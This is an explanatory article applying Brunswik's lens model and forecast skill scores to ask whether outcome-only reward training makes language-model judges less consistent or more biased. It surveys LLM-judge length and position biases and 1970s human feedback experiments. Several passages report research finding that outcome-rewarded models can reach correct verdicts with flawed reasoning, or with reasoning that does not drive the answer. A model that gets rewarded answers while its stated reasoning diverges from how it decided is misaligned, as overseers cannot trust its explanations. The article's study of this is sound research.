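# Does outcome-only reward make AI models' judgments less consistent or more biased?

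## What does the question mean?

A judge can be inaccurate by weighing the evidence wrongly, or by weighing it well on average but inconsistently from case to case. Psychologists have measured these faults separately in people since the 1960s, and some of their experiments suggested that learning by being told only the correct answers harms people's consistency more than their knowledge. Developers now train many language models in a loosely similar way, rewarding them only for whether the final answer is correct. The question is whether this makes a model's judgments less consistent, more biased, both or neither.

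Suppose two teachers, Maria and Tom, grade the same two hundred essays, and a panel of examiners later decides what mark each essay deserved. Both teachers' marks agree equally badly with the panel's. Maria gives too much credit for length, so she would overmark a long essay with little substance by the same amount on Monday and on Friday. Tom looks at the right things and on average gives each about the right weight, but his marks scatter around sound ones because he dwells on the argument in one essay and barely considers it in the next.

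Inconsistency and bias need different remedies. If Tom grades every essay four times, without looking at his earlier marks, and takes the average, much of the scatter cancels. An article on grading in Times Higher Education suggests something like this for courses with only one grader. But even if Maria grades each essay forty times, her average will still favour longer essays. Adding graders who share her bias does not help much either. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) works out the case of twelve evaluators whose individual biases correlate at 0.9, as they might after the same training. Averaging cuts their random error to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the marks look much more dependable, but they remain almost as biased, because averaging reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

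Agreement between repeated scores is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of language-model ratings, shows this using simulated data with a built-in preference for long responses. The usual checks of consistency and agreement did not detect the preference. It appeared only when the gap between model and human scores was compared with response length. The gap grew by 0.23 scale points for roughly every 9.5 extra words.

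### The lens model

The two faults are commonly called bias and noise, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide error into the two in *Noise*. But usage varies. Arbuzov points out that Kahneman and his co-authors count one judge's lasting quirk as noise, because it makes that judge differ from colleagues. By that definition, Maria's preference for length is noise if the other teachers don't share it, and averaging over the whole staff would dilute it. An older vocabulary is better suited to a question about what training does to a single judge.

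It comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to explain visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a judge estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as tomorrow's weather, a patient's disease or the merit of an essay. Its true value is called the criterion. The judge bases the judgment on cues, which are pieces of information such as today's temperature, a symptom or the length of an answer. Cues are fallible and usually overlap. The standard diagram shows the cues in a column in the middle, like a lens, with lines connecting them to the criterion on one side and the judgment on the other. The lines to the criterion show how strongly each cue is related to it, and the lines to the judgment show how much the judge relies on each cue.

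Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the study, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test. The criterion was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. The median correlation between estimates and scores was 0.47. The best weighted sum of the four most valid inkblot cues reached only 0.479, so the typical clinician did nearly as well as any weighted sum of those cues could. Hammond's group also fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients. It predicted the clinician's estimates for the other half well, with a median correlation of 0.85. The fitted weights showed that some clinicians relied on worthless cues and others neglected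 good ones.

Achievement is how closely judgments follow the criterion. Environmental predictability is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion, a limit set by the world rather than the judge. Matching, which psychologists also call knowledge, is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues agrees with how they actually bear on the criterion. Control is how closely the judge's individual judgments follow the judge's own typical weighting. Maria has good control and poor matching, and Tom has the reverse. An equation relates these four quantities.

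Achievement alone would not have distinguished the teachers, and the same is true of real judges. Hammond and his colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which clinicians at three levels of sophistication predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the three groups had similar control but differed in matching, with the more sophisticated clinicians giving the cues weights closer to their actual predictive value. Hammond and David Summers argued in 1972 that acquiring knowledge and controlling its use are distinct processes, so a person could know how to weigh the cues and still fail to do it reliably.

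Control differs from repeatability, which is how consistently a judge gives the same judgment on an identical case. Low repeatability limits control, because a judge who contradicts himself on identical cases cannot follow any rule closely. But a highly repeatable judge can still score low on control, because he might follow a complicated rule exactly and look erratic to anyone who describes his judgments with a simple set of weights. This matters for language models because a developer can turn off the random sampling of words and get nearly the same verdict on the same input every time, yet the model may still give different verdicts on two essays that differ only trivially.

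"Bias" can mean wrong weights on cues, as with Maria, or a constant offset, as with a grader who marks everyone half a point too low. Matching detects wrong weights, but neither matching nor control detects an offset, because taking half a point off every mark leaves all the correlations unchanged. Offsets are common in practice. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 language models with human essay raters and found average offsets from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 points too high, with differences even between two models of the same family.

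Whether a judge counts as biased also depends on the choice of criterion. In the same comparison, human scores followed essay length more than the models' scores did. If the human scores are the criterion, the models give length too little weight. Someone who thinks length should count for little would say that the human raters are the biased ones. The relation between length and human scores also varies across data sets. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation between human scores and word count of 0.71 in one collection and 0.18 in another. A high correlation is not a fault in itself, since longer essays are often better, but Maria gives length more weight than its relation to quality justifies.

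### How developers train a model on outcomes

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that answers like the better one become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older method with the same goal, which first trains a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

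Developers vary the order and sometimes skip a stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning, and released the version from the end of each stage. They also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Such releases are useful for this question because researchers can compare the same model before and after one kind of training.

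An outcome-only reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer or verdict is correct. A program can often check this by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its algorithm drew 16 answers from the model, scored them, and compared each score with the group's average. It then made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the required markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. On a mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

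Outcome-only reward does not specify how the model reaches its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models with outcome-only reward on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 of the tasks the final answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. This finding concerns reasoning text, not cue weights, so it does not settle anything about matching or control. It does show that accuracy can rise alongside quite different changes in how the model reaches its answers.

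A reward that also depends directly on consistency is not outcome-only. For example, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for the correct answer, but adds a bonus when the model picks the same answer after two candidates swap places and a penalty when it does not. The human counterpart of outcome-only reward is outcome feedback, in which an experimenter tells a person only the correct answer after each case.

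### Language models as judges

The natural place to look for inconsistency or bias is an LLM judge, a language model that scores an answer or compares two. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists evaluation, training and building data sets among the uses of such judges. A judge can also supply the reward for training another model, so the judge's errors affect what that model learns. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), for example, a fast judge model scores every answer of a research agent and passes doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

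Such judges show both of the teachers' faults. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating grading criteria, lists sensitivity to the length and position of answers as a systematic bias, and also names inconsistency across repeated assessments as a problem. DeepSeek's engineers faced both problems when they used a model to label preference data. They asked it about each pair of answers four times, put the answers in random order each time, and averaged the verdicts. This deals with inconsistency and with any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, but not with a preference for long answers, so they separately made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the data set.

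Developers increasingly train judges by reinforcement learning as well. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method. The judge reads two answers, writes out its reasons and gives a verdict, earning 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. Every word of the written reasons receives the same credit. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily be right for a poor reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that one small judge model combined a correct preference with a flawed critique 44% of the time, and two strong commercial models did so 26% and 34% of the time. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics problems. An outcome-only reward cannot distinguish those lucky verdicts from sound ones. This is the main reason to suspect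 that it might harm judgment, but it doesn't show whether the harm would be inconsistency, bias or something else.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis borrowed from the human experiments is that training a model on outcomes alone lowers its control but leaves its matching intact or improves it, which would make the model resemble Tom.

The model could just as well come to resemble Maria. If longer answers happen to win in most training pairs, the reward strengthens the model's reliance on length, and the model may then rely on length with perfect consistency in new cases where it means little. Training would then lower matching without changing control. Or training might lower both, if the model picks up bad cues and uses them inconsistently.

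The remaining rival hypothesis is that training increases control but leaves matching wrong. Hong and colleagues give some reason to take it seriously. They distinguish how a judge chooses and weights criteria from how rigorously it applies them, and argue that outcome-only training works well where the decisive criterion is clear, as in mathematics or code, but shapes the choice of criteria only indirectly. They also note that such training tends to make a model's output less varied, which should make its verdicts change less often between runs. The human-inspired hypothesis predicts the opposite.

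The table lists the results that would favour each claim when one model is tested on the same new cases before and after training. "Fitted weights" are the weights on cues that best reproduce the model's own judgments.

| Claim about outcome-only training | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Lowers control; matching holds or improves | The fitted weights suit the criterion as well as before or better, but predict the model's individual judgments less well |
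| Lowers matching; control holds | The fitted weights predict the judgments as well as before, but have moved away from what the cues are worth |
| Lowers both | The fitted weights have moved away from what the cues are worth and also predict the judgments less well |
| Raises control; matching stays wrong | The fitted weights predict the judgments better than before, and are as far from what the cues are worth as they were |

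Averaging several runs is a rougher test. It should recover much of the lost accuracy if training has mainly added scatter between runs, but little if training has mainly shifted the weights. The test misses unevenness that repeats exactly from run to run, so recovering little accuracy does not rule out low control.

Accuracy by itself does little to distinguish these hypotheses. It could rise under the original hypothesis, if better matching outweighed poorer control, or under the last rival, because a steadier judge with mediocre weights is still more accurate than an unsteady one. A before-and-after difference also needs a comparison group, such as the same starting model given supervised fine-tuning on the same cases. Without one, a change might come from extra training of any kind rather than from outcome-only reward.

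## How does the lens model equation separate knowledge from control?

An analyst separates a judge's weights from the way the judge applies them by fitting two formulas to the same cases. For the two teachers, the analyst would score each of the two hundred essays on a few cues, such as length, quality of argument and number of spelling mistakes. The analyst would then use linear regression to find the weighted sum of those cues that comes closest to the panel's marks, meaning the one with the smallest total of squared gaps between the sum and the marks. The weights in that formula show what each cue is worth. Fitting a second formula to Tom's marks gives another set of weights, which show how he used each cue on average.

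In 1964, Hammond and his collaborators published an equation connecting the two regressions. Ledyard Tucker reworked it in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964), and psychologists have mostly used Tucker's version since.

### Deriving the equation

Write Y_e for the criterion (e for environment) and Y_s for the judgment (s for subject, the person under study). Each regression splits its target into a part P that the cues predict and a leftover U that they don't:

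Y_e = P_e + U_e

Y_s = P_s + U_s

Now rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling doesn't change a correlation, and with these units achievement, r_a, is simply the average across all cases of Y_e times Y_s. Multiplying out the two sums gives four averages:

r_a = avg(P_e·P_s) + avg(P_e·U_s) + avg(U_e·P_s) + avg(U_e·U_s)

The two middle averages are zero because each leftover is uncorrelated with every cue. If a leftover still correlated with a cue, the analyst could shrink the leftover by changing that cue's weight, so the weights would not have been the best ones. A leftover that is uncorrelated with every cue is also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including P_e and P_s.

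The average product of two quantities with mean zero equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Matching, G, is the correlation between P_e and P_s. Unmodelled agreement, C, is the correlation between U_e and U_s. The standard deviation of P_e is R_e, because Y_e has a variance of 1 and the cues account for a share R_e² of it. That leaves a variance of 1 − R_e² for U_e, and the same reasoning on the judge's side gives R_s for P_s and √(1 − R_s²) for the standard deviation of U_s. Substituting these gives Tucker's form:

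r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The derivation assumes nothing about how the judge thinks. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) calls the equation a mathematical identity, and it holds even if neither the world nor the judge follows a linear rule. It does require both regressions to use the same cues and the same cases. If the judge's regression includes cues that the criterion's regression omits, the middle averages may not be zero. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) gives a version for that case.

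### What the terms mean

When C is zero, environmental predictability, R_e, is a ceiling on achievement, since no judge can have a G or an R_s above 1.

G compares the two weighted sums and does not measure how consistently the judge applies his own weights. A large change in the weights may lower G only slightly. Suppose argument should get three times the weight of evidence, and the two cues vary equally and independently. A grader who weighs them equally still has a G of 0.89. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as good qualities in essays often do, G is 0.96. G can be negative when a judge mostly counts cues in the wrong direction, and *Represented but misread* (2026) reports negative values for several language models.

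Control, R_s, is the correlation between the judge's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) describes it as how consistently the judge applies the decision rule.

C is harder to interpret. If the panel and Tom both reward originality, but the analyst didn't list it as a cue, the same essays will have high leftovers on both sides and C will be positive. Karelaia and Hogarth note that nonlinear use of the listed cues can also make C nonzero. In an extreme case, there are two independent yes-or-no cues, each "yes" half the time, and the criterion is high exactly when they agree. No weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion, so R_e is zero. A judge who knows the rule has an R_s of zero, a C of 1 and perfect achievement.

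The term containing C drops out of the equation when C is zero, and also when either R_e or R_s equals 1, because then one side has no residual to correlate with the other's. In many laboratory experiments, the experimenter generates the criterion from the listed cues plus random noise. Nobody can anticipate the noise, so C should be close to zero. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed this for the many experimental papers that reported no value for C. The assumption is much less safe for essays, diagnoses or answers from a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant cues.

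### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose the cues predict the panel's marks well, with an R_e of 0.90, and C is zero. Tom has a G of 0.95 and an R_s of 0.70, while Maria has a G of 0.70 and an R_s of 0.95. Both reach an achievement of 0.60 (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70). Karelaia and Hogarth also consider G·R_s, which measures the judge's contribution apart from the predictability of the task, but that is also the same for both teachers, at 0.67.

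An analyst can see the difference by replacing each teacher with the weighted sum fitted to that teacher's own marks. The sum applies the teacher's weights without lapses, so R_s becomes 1, the term containing C disappears, and achievement becomes G·R_e.

| | Tom | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, G | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Control, R_s | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Achievement, r_a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Achievement of the model of the teacher's own marks, G·R_e | 0.86 | 0.63 |
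| Achievement after learning the right weights, with the same control | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Achievement of the average of four gradings | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Tom gains a great deal from the replacement and Maria almost nothing. If someone teaches them the right weights instead, Maria gains a great deal and Tom almost nothing. The last row assumes that the part of a teacher's marks that the weighted sum misses is random and independent from one grading to the next. Under that assumption, four gradings are enough to bring Tom more than halfway to his model.

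The analyst fits the weights to Tom's marks alone and needs the panel's marks only to check the result. The fitted model is still more accurate than Tom. Psychologists call this procedure bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

### Goldberg's clinicians

The classic real example is Goldberg's *Man versus model of man* (1970). In that study, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The clinicians saw each patient's profile of scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. Goldberg used 11 of those scores as cues. This was a hard test for a weighted sum because clinicians believed they had to read the scores as a pattern rather than just add them up.

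The typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an R_s of 0.77, a C of 0.08 and an achievement of 0.28, and R_e was 0.46. The models of the clinicians had an average achievement of 0.31, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were built from.

The success rate is high and the gain is small, and the equation accounts for both. Perfect consistency raised achievement by G·R_e·(1 − R_s), or about 0.07. But the clinicians also picked up something valid that the weighted sum missed, and discarding it lowered achievement by C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²), or about 0.05. The difference matches the 0.03 that Goldberg found, allowing for rounding. In one of the seven samples, with 181 patients, the loss was larger than the gain. C was 0.19 in that sample, and the typical clinician's achievement was 0.20, against 0.13 for the model.

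Goldberg also checked that the models' advantage didn't come only from fitting quirks of the profiles used to build them. Models built on a tenth of the profiles were more accurate than their clinicians on the remaining nine tenths in 72% of comparisons. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling a typical clinician. The average rating had an achievement of 0.35 and an R_s of 0.89, and replacing it with its own model lowered achievement slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the scatter that a model would remove.

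Goldberg took the results to support Dudycha and Naylor's earlier claim that people tend to arrive at "correct" strategies but then fail to follow them consistently. The data do show inconsistency, but a G of 0.68 is hard to call a correct strategy. Setting G to 1 in the equation, with everything else unchanged, raises the typical clinician's achievement to about 0.40, while perfect control with the original weights gives only 0.31. By this calculation, the clinicians lost more accuracy through their weights than through inconsistency, although people often cite the study as evidence about inconsistency. The either-or diagnosis probably lowers all of these figures somewhat. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found higher values for the equation's components after correcting 31 studies for measurement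 error and for splitting a graded quantity into two categories.

Results elsewhere vary a lot. In one study that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, 98 psychology graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades, and replacing their predictions with those of their models raised achievement by 0.17. But in another, five students who estimated IQ from inkblot-test profiles did better than their models by 0.19. That study used only 30 profiles with ten cues each, which is little data for fitting weights.

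A linear model can do well even when the true rule isn't a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule with interacting cues (the size, shape and colour of objects) by getting outcome feedback on every trial. One participant's judgments eventually correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89.

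However, a successful model of a judge is weak evidence that the judge's weights were good. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the decision maker's throat with Occam's razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also outperformed real judges. When the cues all point the same way and overlap, most sensible-looking sets of weights give similar rankings, so G can be high even if the weights are inaccurate. For a trained AI model, it therefore isn't enough to show that the fitted weights are more accurate than the model's own verdicts. We also need G, and preferably the individual weights, before and after training.

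### Offset and spread

Achievement is a correlation, so a wrong spread doesn't affect it, just as a constant offset doesn't. If Tom stretched his marks evenly until the gap between the best and worst doubled, r_a, G, R_s and C would all stay the same, even though the change could push a student below the pass mark.

Weather forecasters have the same problem, and Murphy dealt with it in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (1988). A skill score compares a forecaster's mean squared error with the error of some simple reference. Take as the reference a lazy grader who gives every essay the panel's average mark. Its mean squared error is the variance of the panel's marks, so

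skill = 1 − (judge's mean squared error ÷ variance of the criterion)

Perfect judgments have a skill of 1, the lazy grader has 0, and there is no lower limit. Let k be the standard deviation of the judgments divided by that of the criterion, and let d be the average error of the judgments in units of the criterion's standard deviation. Expanding the squared error turns the ratio in brackets into d² + k² + 1 − 2·r_a·k. Subtracting that from 1 and completing the square gives

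skill = r_a² − (r_a − k)² − d²

Murphy calls d² unconditional bias, the penalty for being too high or too low on average. The term (r_a − k)² is conditional bias, the penalty for a wrong spread. It is conditional because the error depends on the level of the judgment. When k is larger than r_a, high marks tend to be too high and low marks too low. The best spread is k = r_a, so a judge who knows little should keep his marks close to the average.

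Suppose Tom's marks have the right average and are as spread out as the panel's, so that k is 1. His squared correlation is 0.36, and subtracting a spread penalty of 0.16 leaves a skill of 0.20. If he also marks half a standard deviation too low, he loses another 0.25, which brings his skill to −0.05, slightly worse than the lazy grader's. His achievement is still 0.60. Rescaling and shifting his marks would bring his skill up to 0.36, even if he learned nothing more about essays. For this reason, Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, treat a squared correlation as a measure of potential skill, not actual skill.

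Replacing a judge's judgments with those of a fitted weighted sum also reduces their spread, multiplying it by R_s. If Tom and Maria both start with a skill of 0.20, Tom's model reaches a skill of 0.71 and Maria's reaches 0.29. The replacement leaves any offset unchanged, because a regression reproduces the average of the judgments it is fitted to.

Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, combined the two decompositions by using the lens model to expand the correlation in Murphy's formula. Besides the two biases, their components are environmental predictability, the match between forecaster and environment, the fidelity of the information system, the reliability of information acquisition, and the reliability of information processing. Fidelity is how accurately the cues available to the judge reflect the conditions they stand for. The simpler equation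 counts both kinds of reliability as control. Tom might weigh argument the same way in every essay but misread its quality, or he might read its quality accurately but weigh it differently from essay to essay.

### Several things called bias

In the forecast-verification guide from the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, "bias" means only the offset between the average forecast and the average observation. The table lists this alongside the other faults called "bias".

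| Fault | Where it appears | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Unconditional bias; r_a doesn't change | Subtracting the average error |
| Judgments too spread out or too bunched | Conditional bias; r_a doesn't change | Rescaling the judgments |
| Wrong weights on valid cues | Lower G | Better weights |
| Reliance on an invalid cue | Lower G if the analyst listed the cue; lower R_s if not | Dropping the cue |

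The last row can seriously mislead an analyst. Suppose a grader always gives equal weight to argument and handwriting, and handwriting varies independently of argument and has nothing to do with merit. If the analyst lists both cues, the grader has an R_s of 1 and a G of 0.71. If the analyst lists only argument, the effect of handwriting goes into the residual, and the grader has a G of 1 and an R_s of 0.71. Achievement is the same in both analyses, but omitting handwriting makes a steady bias look like inconsistency.

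An invalid cue can also be harder to detect when it is correlated with a valid one. Suppose length adds nothing once argument is known, but longer essays tend to argue better, with a correlation of 0.5. A grader who weighs argument and length equally then has a G of 0.87. In a new batch of essays where length and argument are unrelated, the same grader, using the same weights, has a G of 0.71. A test on cases similar to the training cases would therefore understate how much a judge relies on length.

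A nonlinear rule also lowers R_s, even when the judge applies it consistently. If a grader ignores style unless the argument is sound, and then counts it heavily, his scores on many essays will differ from what any fixed set of weights predicts, even though he never contradicts himself. Kaufmann and colleagues add that when a judge combines cues this way, the importance of any single cue may be impossible to assess. The regression leaves the same kind of unexplained variation for this grader as for an erratic one, so distinguishing them requires repeated judgments of identical cases.

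## Did outcome feedback make human judges less consistent?

In one kind of laboratory task, where people learned to predict a noisy number from a few abstract cues, seeing the correct answer after every case probably made them apply what they knew less consistently than they otherwise would have. But only a handful of experiments from the 1970s tested this directly, and most were small. Much of the other evidence that psychologists cite supports a weaker claim, that people can know a rule before they can apply it consistently.

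Nearly all of these experiments use a design called multiple-cue probability learning. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this design and its single-cue version. In an early example, Todd and Hammond (1965) showed students cards with a circle, a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The cues were the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and the pointer, and the criterion was a number on the back of the card. Students guessed the number from the front and, under outcome feedback, then saw the right one. They had no prior opinions about how much each cue should count, so they could learn the weights only from what the experimenter told or showed them. In most such experiments the criterion also contains random noise, so even perfect weights don't give perfect predictions.

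### Knowing a rule and following it

In *Cognitive control* (Psychological Review, 1972), Hammond and Summers argued that poor judgment often comes from incomplete control rather than incomplete knowledge, and that cognitive feedback matters for developing control in a way that outcome feedback does not. Cognitive feedback is information about how the cues relate to the criterion, to the judge's own judgments, or to both. When it covers only the cues' relation to the criterion, it is called task information.

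In the same year, the two worked with Deane to apply this idea to tasks with complex, nonlinear rules, where people typically judge poorly and improve slowly. They ran two experiments with 100 undergraduates and concluded that the results supported distinguishing how well people acquire knowledge of a task from how well they apply it.

In a dissertation by Schenck (1969), groups of ten practised a two-cue task for 240 trials. Schenck varied how predictable the task was and how much the cues overlapped. The participants matched the right weights almost perfectly. At least when the two cues were equally valid, their achievement was therefore close to R_e·R_s, and almost all their loss beyond the task's noise came from imperfect control. However, equal weights are probably the easiest to guess.

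This result shows that a person can know the right weights and still apply them inconsistently. It doesn't show that outcome feedback caused the inconsistency, because Schenck varied the task and not the feedback. Testing that would require comparing people who saw outcomes with people who didn't.

Judges may also be inconsistent because a rule is hard to apply. Brehmer (1969) found that 40 undergraduates could learn configural relations, in which the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. A complicated rule can still be hard to follow after people have learned it. In a 1971 experiment by Brehmer, people only had to assign numbers to lines according to a rule, and they did better when the number rose steadily with length than when the rule was falling or U-shaped. Brehmer and Svensson (1976) then tried to train 72 undergraduates to use nonlinear rules. The students improved somewhat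 with practice, but according to Holzworth, the experimenters could not attribute the improvement to feedback, and cognitive feedback worked no better than outcome feedback.

People can also have fairly good control when they learn from outcome feedback. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people 200 trials of a task with three cues. Their judgments correlated about 0.73 with the criterion, and the best possible weights would have reached 0.83. R_s was about 0.90. The judgments correlated about 0.85 with the optimal predictions, and since that correlation equals G·R_s, G must have been about 0.94. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and people's weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. So they had learned nearly the right weights and followed them quite closely.

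People usually become more consistent as they learn from outcomes. As part of a drug study, Gritz (1975) gave 28 patients with mild depression a task with two cues and outcome feedback on each of 60 trials. Their knowledge and consistency both rose over the trials. Björkman (1968) found that people's responses to a single cue became less variable with training. The claim that outcome feedback makes people less consistent therefore typically has to mean that they would have become even more consistent if they had learned some other way.

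### Outcomes against other kinds of feedback

Todd and Hammond made that kind of comparison by dividing 72 undergraduates among three kinds of feedback in two tasks, with only 12 people in each condition. One group saw outcomes. Another received lens model feedback, which let them compare how much they relied on each cue with how much weight it deserved. A third received both. Lens model feedback helped people more than outcomes did, and adding outcomes to it brought no further benefit.

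Later experiments separated the components. Rudestam, Sherman and Jarnecke (1974), in *Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue*, asked 96 people to sort drawings of human-like figures into categories that were a linear function of four facial cues. After each figure, one group heard only whether they were right or wrong, and another learned the correct category. Of the other two groups, one received the values of the cues and the other received the function linking the cues to the categories. People with lens-model feedback gained more knowledge than those with outcome feedback, had greater control over how they used it, and judged more accurately.

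Steinmann (1974) also found gains in both components, though with only 16 women, over eight tasks. Four received outcomes, four statistical information about the task, and eight that information plus statistics on their own performance. Both kinds of statistical information improved consistency and knowledge more than outcomes did. As the women moved from task to task, the benefit of earlier training came from better consistency, not better knowledge, which makes sense if consistency is partly a general skill and weights are specific to a task. Lindell (1976) compared outcomes with cognitive feedback in several linear tasks. Cognitive feedback was better even in the simpler tasks, and its advantage was largest in the most complex.

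These results support using cognitive feedback, but they are weak evidence against outcomes, because one group saw only outcomes and the other saw only statistical information. Suppose an examiner gives Tom a chart of how the marks he awards depend on argument, length and spelling, and he becomes more consistent than a colleague who sees only the panel's marks. The chart may have helped Tom without the panel's marks having made his colleague less consistent. Lens feedback also improved both knowledge and control in two of these experiments, so those results don't support the idea that outcomes are bad for control in particular.

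### Taking the outcomes away

A better test holds the other information fixed and varies only whether people see outcomes. Todd and Hammond made one such comparison, giving people lens model feedback with or without outcomes, and found no advantage from adding outcomes. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 undergraduates outcomes, task information or both, and reported that outcomes were unnecessary for improvement and also impeded it.

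The experiment had only about ten students per group, which is small for a study that later literature relies on so heavily. The harm it found was to overall performance. Loss of control is a natural explanation, since the students with task information already had the right weights. But a student who sees a run of surprising outcomes might also lower G by abandoning good weights for worse ones, even while applying the new ones steadily.

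Howson (1977) found a similar pattern in a dissertation. A computer first gave all participants complete instructions about the task. In later trials, those who saw "probabilistic" feedback, presumably outcomes that included random noise, did worse than those who saw no feedback.

The most direct test of consistency is by Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976), who criticised earlier studies for often lacking a control group with no feedback. In two experiments with 160 undergraduates, they independently varied whether people saw outcomes, whether they learned how they had been using the cues, and whether they received task information. This let them compare people who saw outcomes with people who didn't but were otherwise given the same feedback. According to Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback made people significantly less consistent, and task information significantly improved matching. Telling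 people how they had been using the cues helped only in combination with task information, and only when the task was highly predictable.

This fits well with the idea of two separate processes, since one kind of information changed how consistently people judged and another changed what they knew. It is the best evidence that outcome feedback can make people's judgments less consistent, although a statistically significant difference is not necessarily large.

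Holzworth and Doherty (1976) reached a similar conclusion in two experiments with 58 undergraduates. In the first experiment, everyone saw outcomes over 150 trials, and three groups also received extra feedback of some kind. Everyone improved, and no group did better than the one with outcomes alone. The researchers then added two groups that never saw outcomes. One received lens model feedback and the other received the "predicted criterion", the value that the best weighted sum gives for a particular case. Consistency rose sharply in these groups, and achievement rose with it. This comparison is less secure than the one by Schmitt and colleagues because it appears to compare later groups with earlier ones.

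People in the predicted-criterion group also received a numerical answer after every case, but theirs was free of noise. If they became steadier than people who saw the real outcomes, the difference is more likely due to noise in the outcomes than to giving answers case by case. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) varied the noise directly, using two simple judgment tasks with three levels of error in the outcomes that people saw. More error led to worse performance, mainly through poorer control, and there was some evidence that learning was also less stable.

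Other researchers let people learn from outcomes and then stopped showing them the outcomes. Several found that people's judgments correlated more strongly with the cues afterwards. Bauer (1971) replicated this, though the rise was significant only when a week had passed since training. People in the same experiment who estimated frequencies, instead of just making predictions, showed the opposite trend.

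Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) examined why the correlation rises by studying 96 high-school students who were learning to use a single cue. Once feedback stopped, the correlation between the cue and the students' judgments increased, but this was because their judgments responded more steeply to the cue.

R_s can rise without a judge becoming more consistent, which complicates any study that uses it to measure consistency. Suppose Tom raises his mark by 4 points for each standard deviation of improvement in an essay's argument, and his marks scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 4 points. With argument as the only cue, his R_s is 4 ÷ √(4² + 4²), or 0.71. If he now raises his marks by 6 points instead, with the same scatter, his R_s becomes 6 ÷ √(6² + 4²), or 0.83. His marks have become more extreme, but he is no more likely than before to give the same essay the same mark twice.

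So R_s measures scatter only relative to how strongly a judge responds to the cues. When outcome feedback lowers R_s, people might be judging more erratically, or they might be responding more cautiously to the cues with the same amount of scatter, which is often good in a noisy task. An experimenter can tell these apart only by reporting the slope and the scatter separately, or by giving people identical cases more than once. "Consistency" in the 1976 experiments most likely means R_s, so their results are ambiguous in the same way.

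### Tasks in which outcomes did no harm

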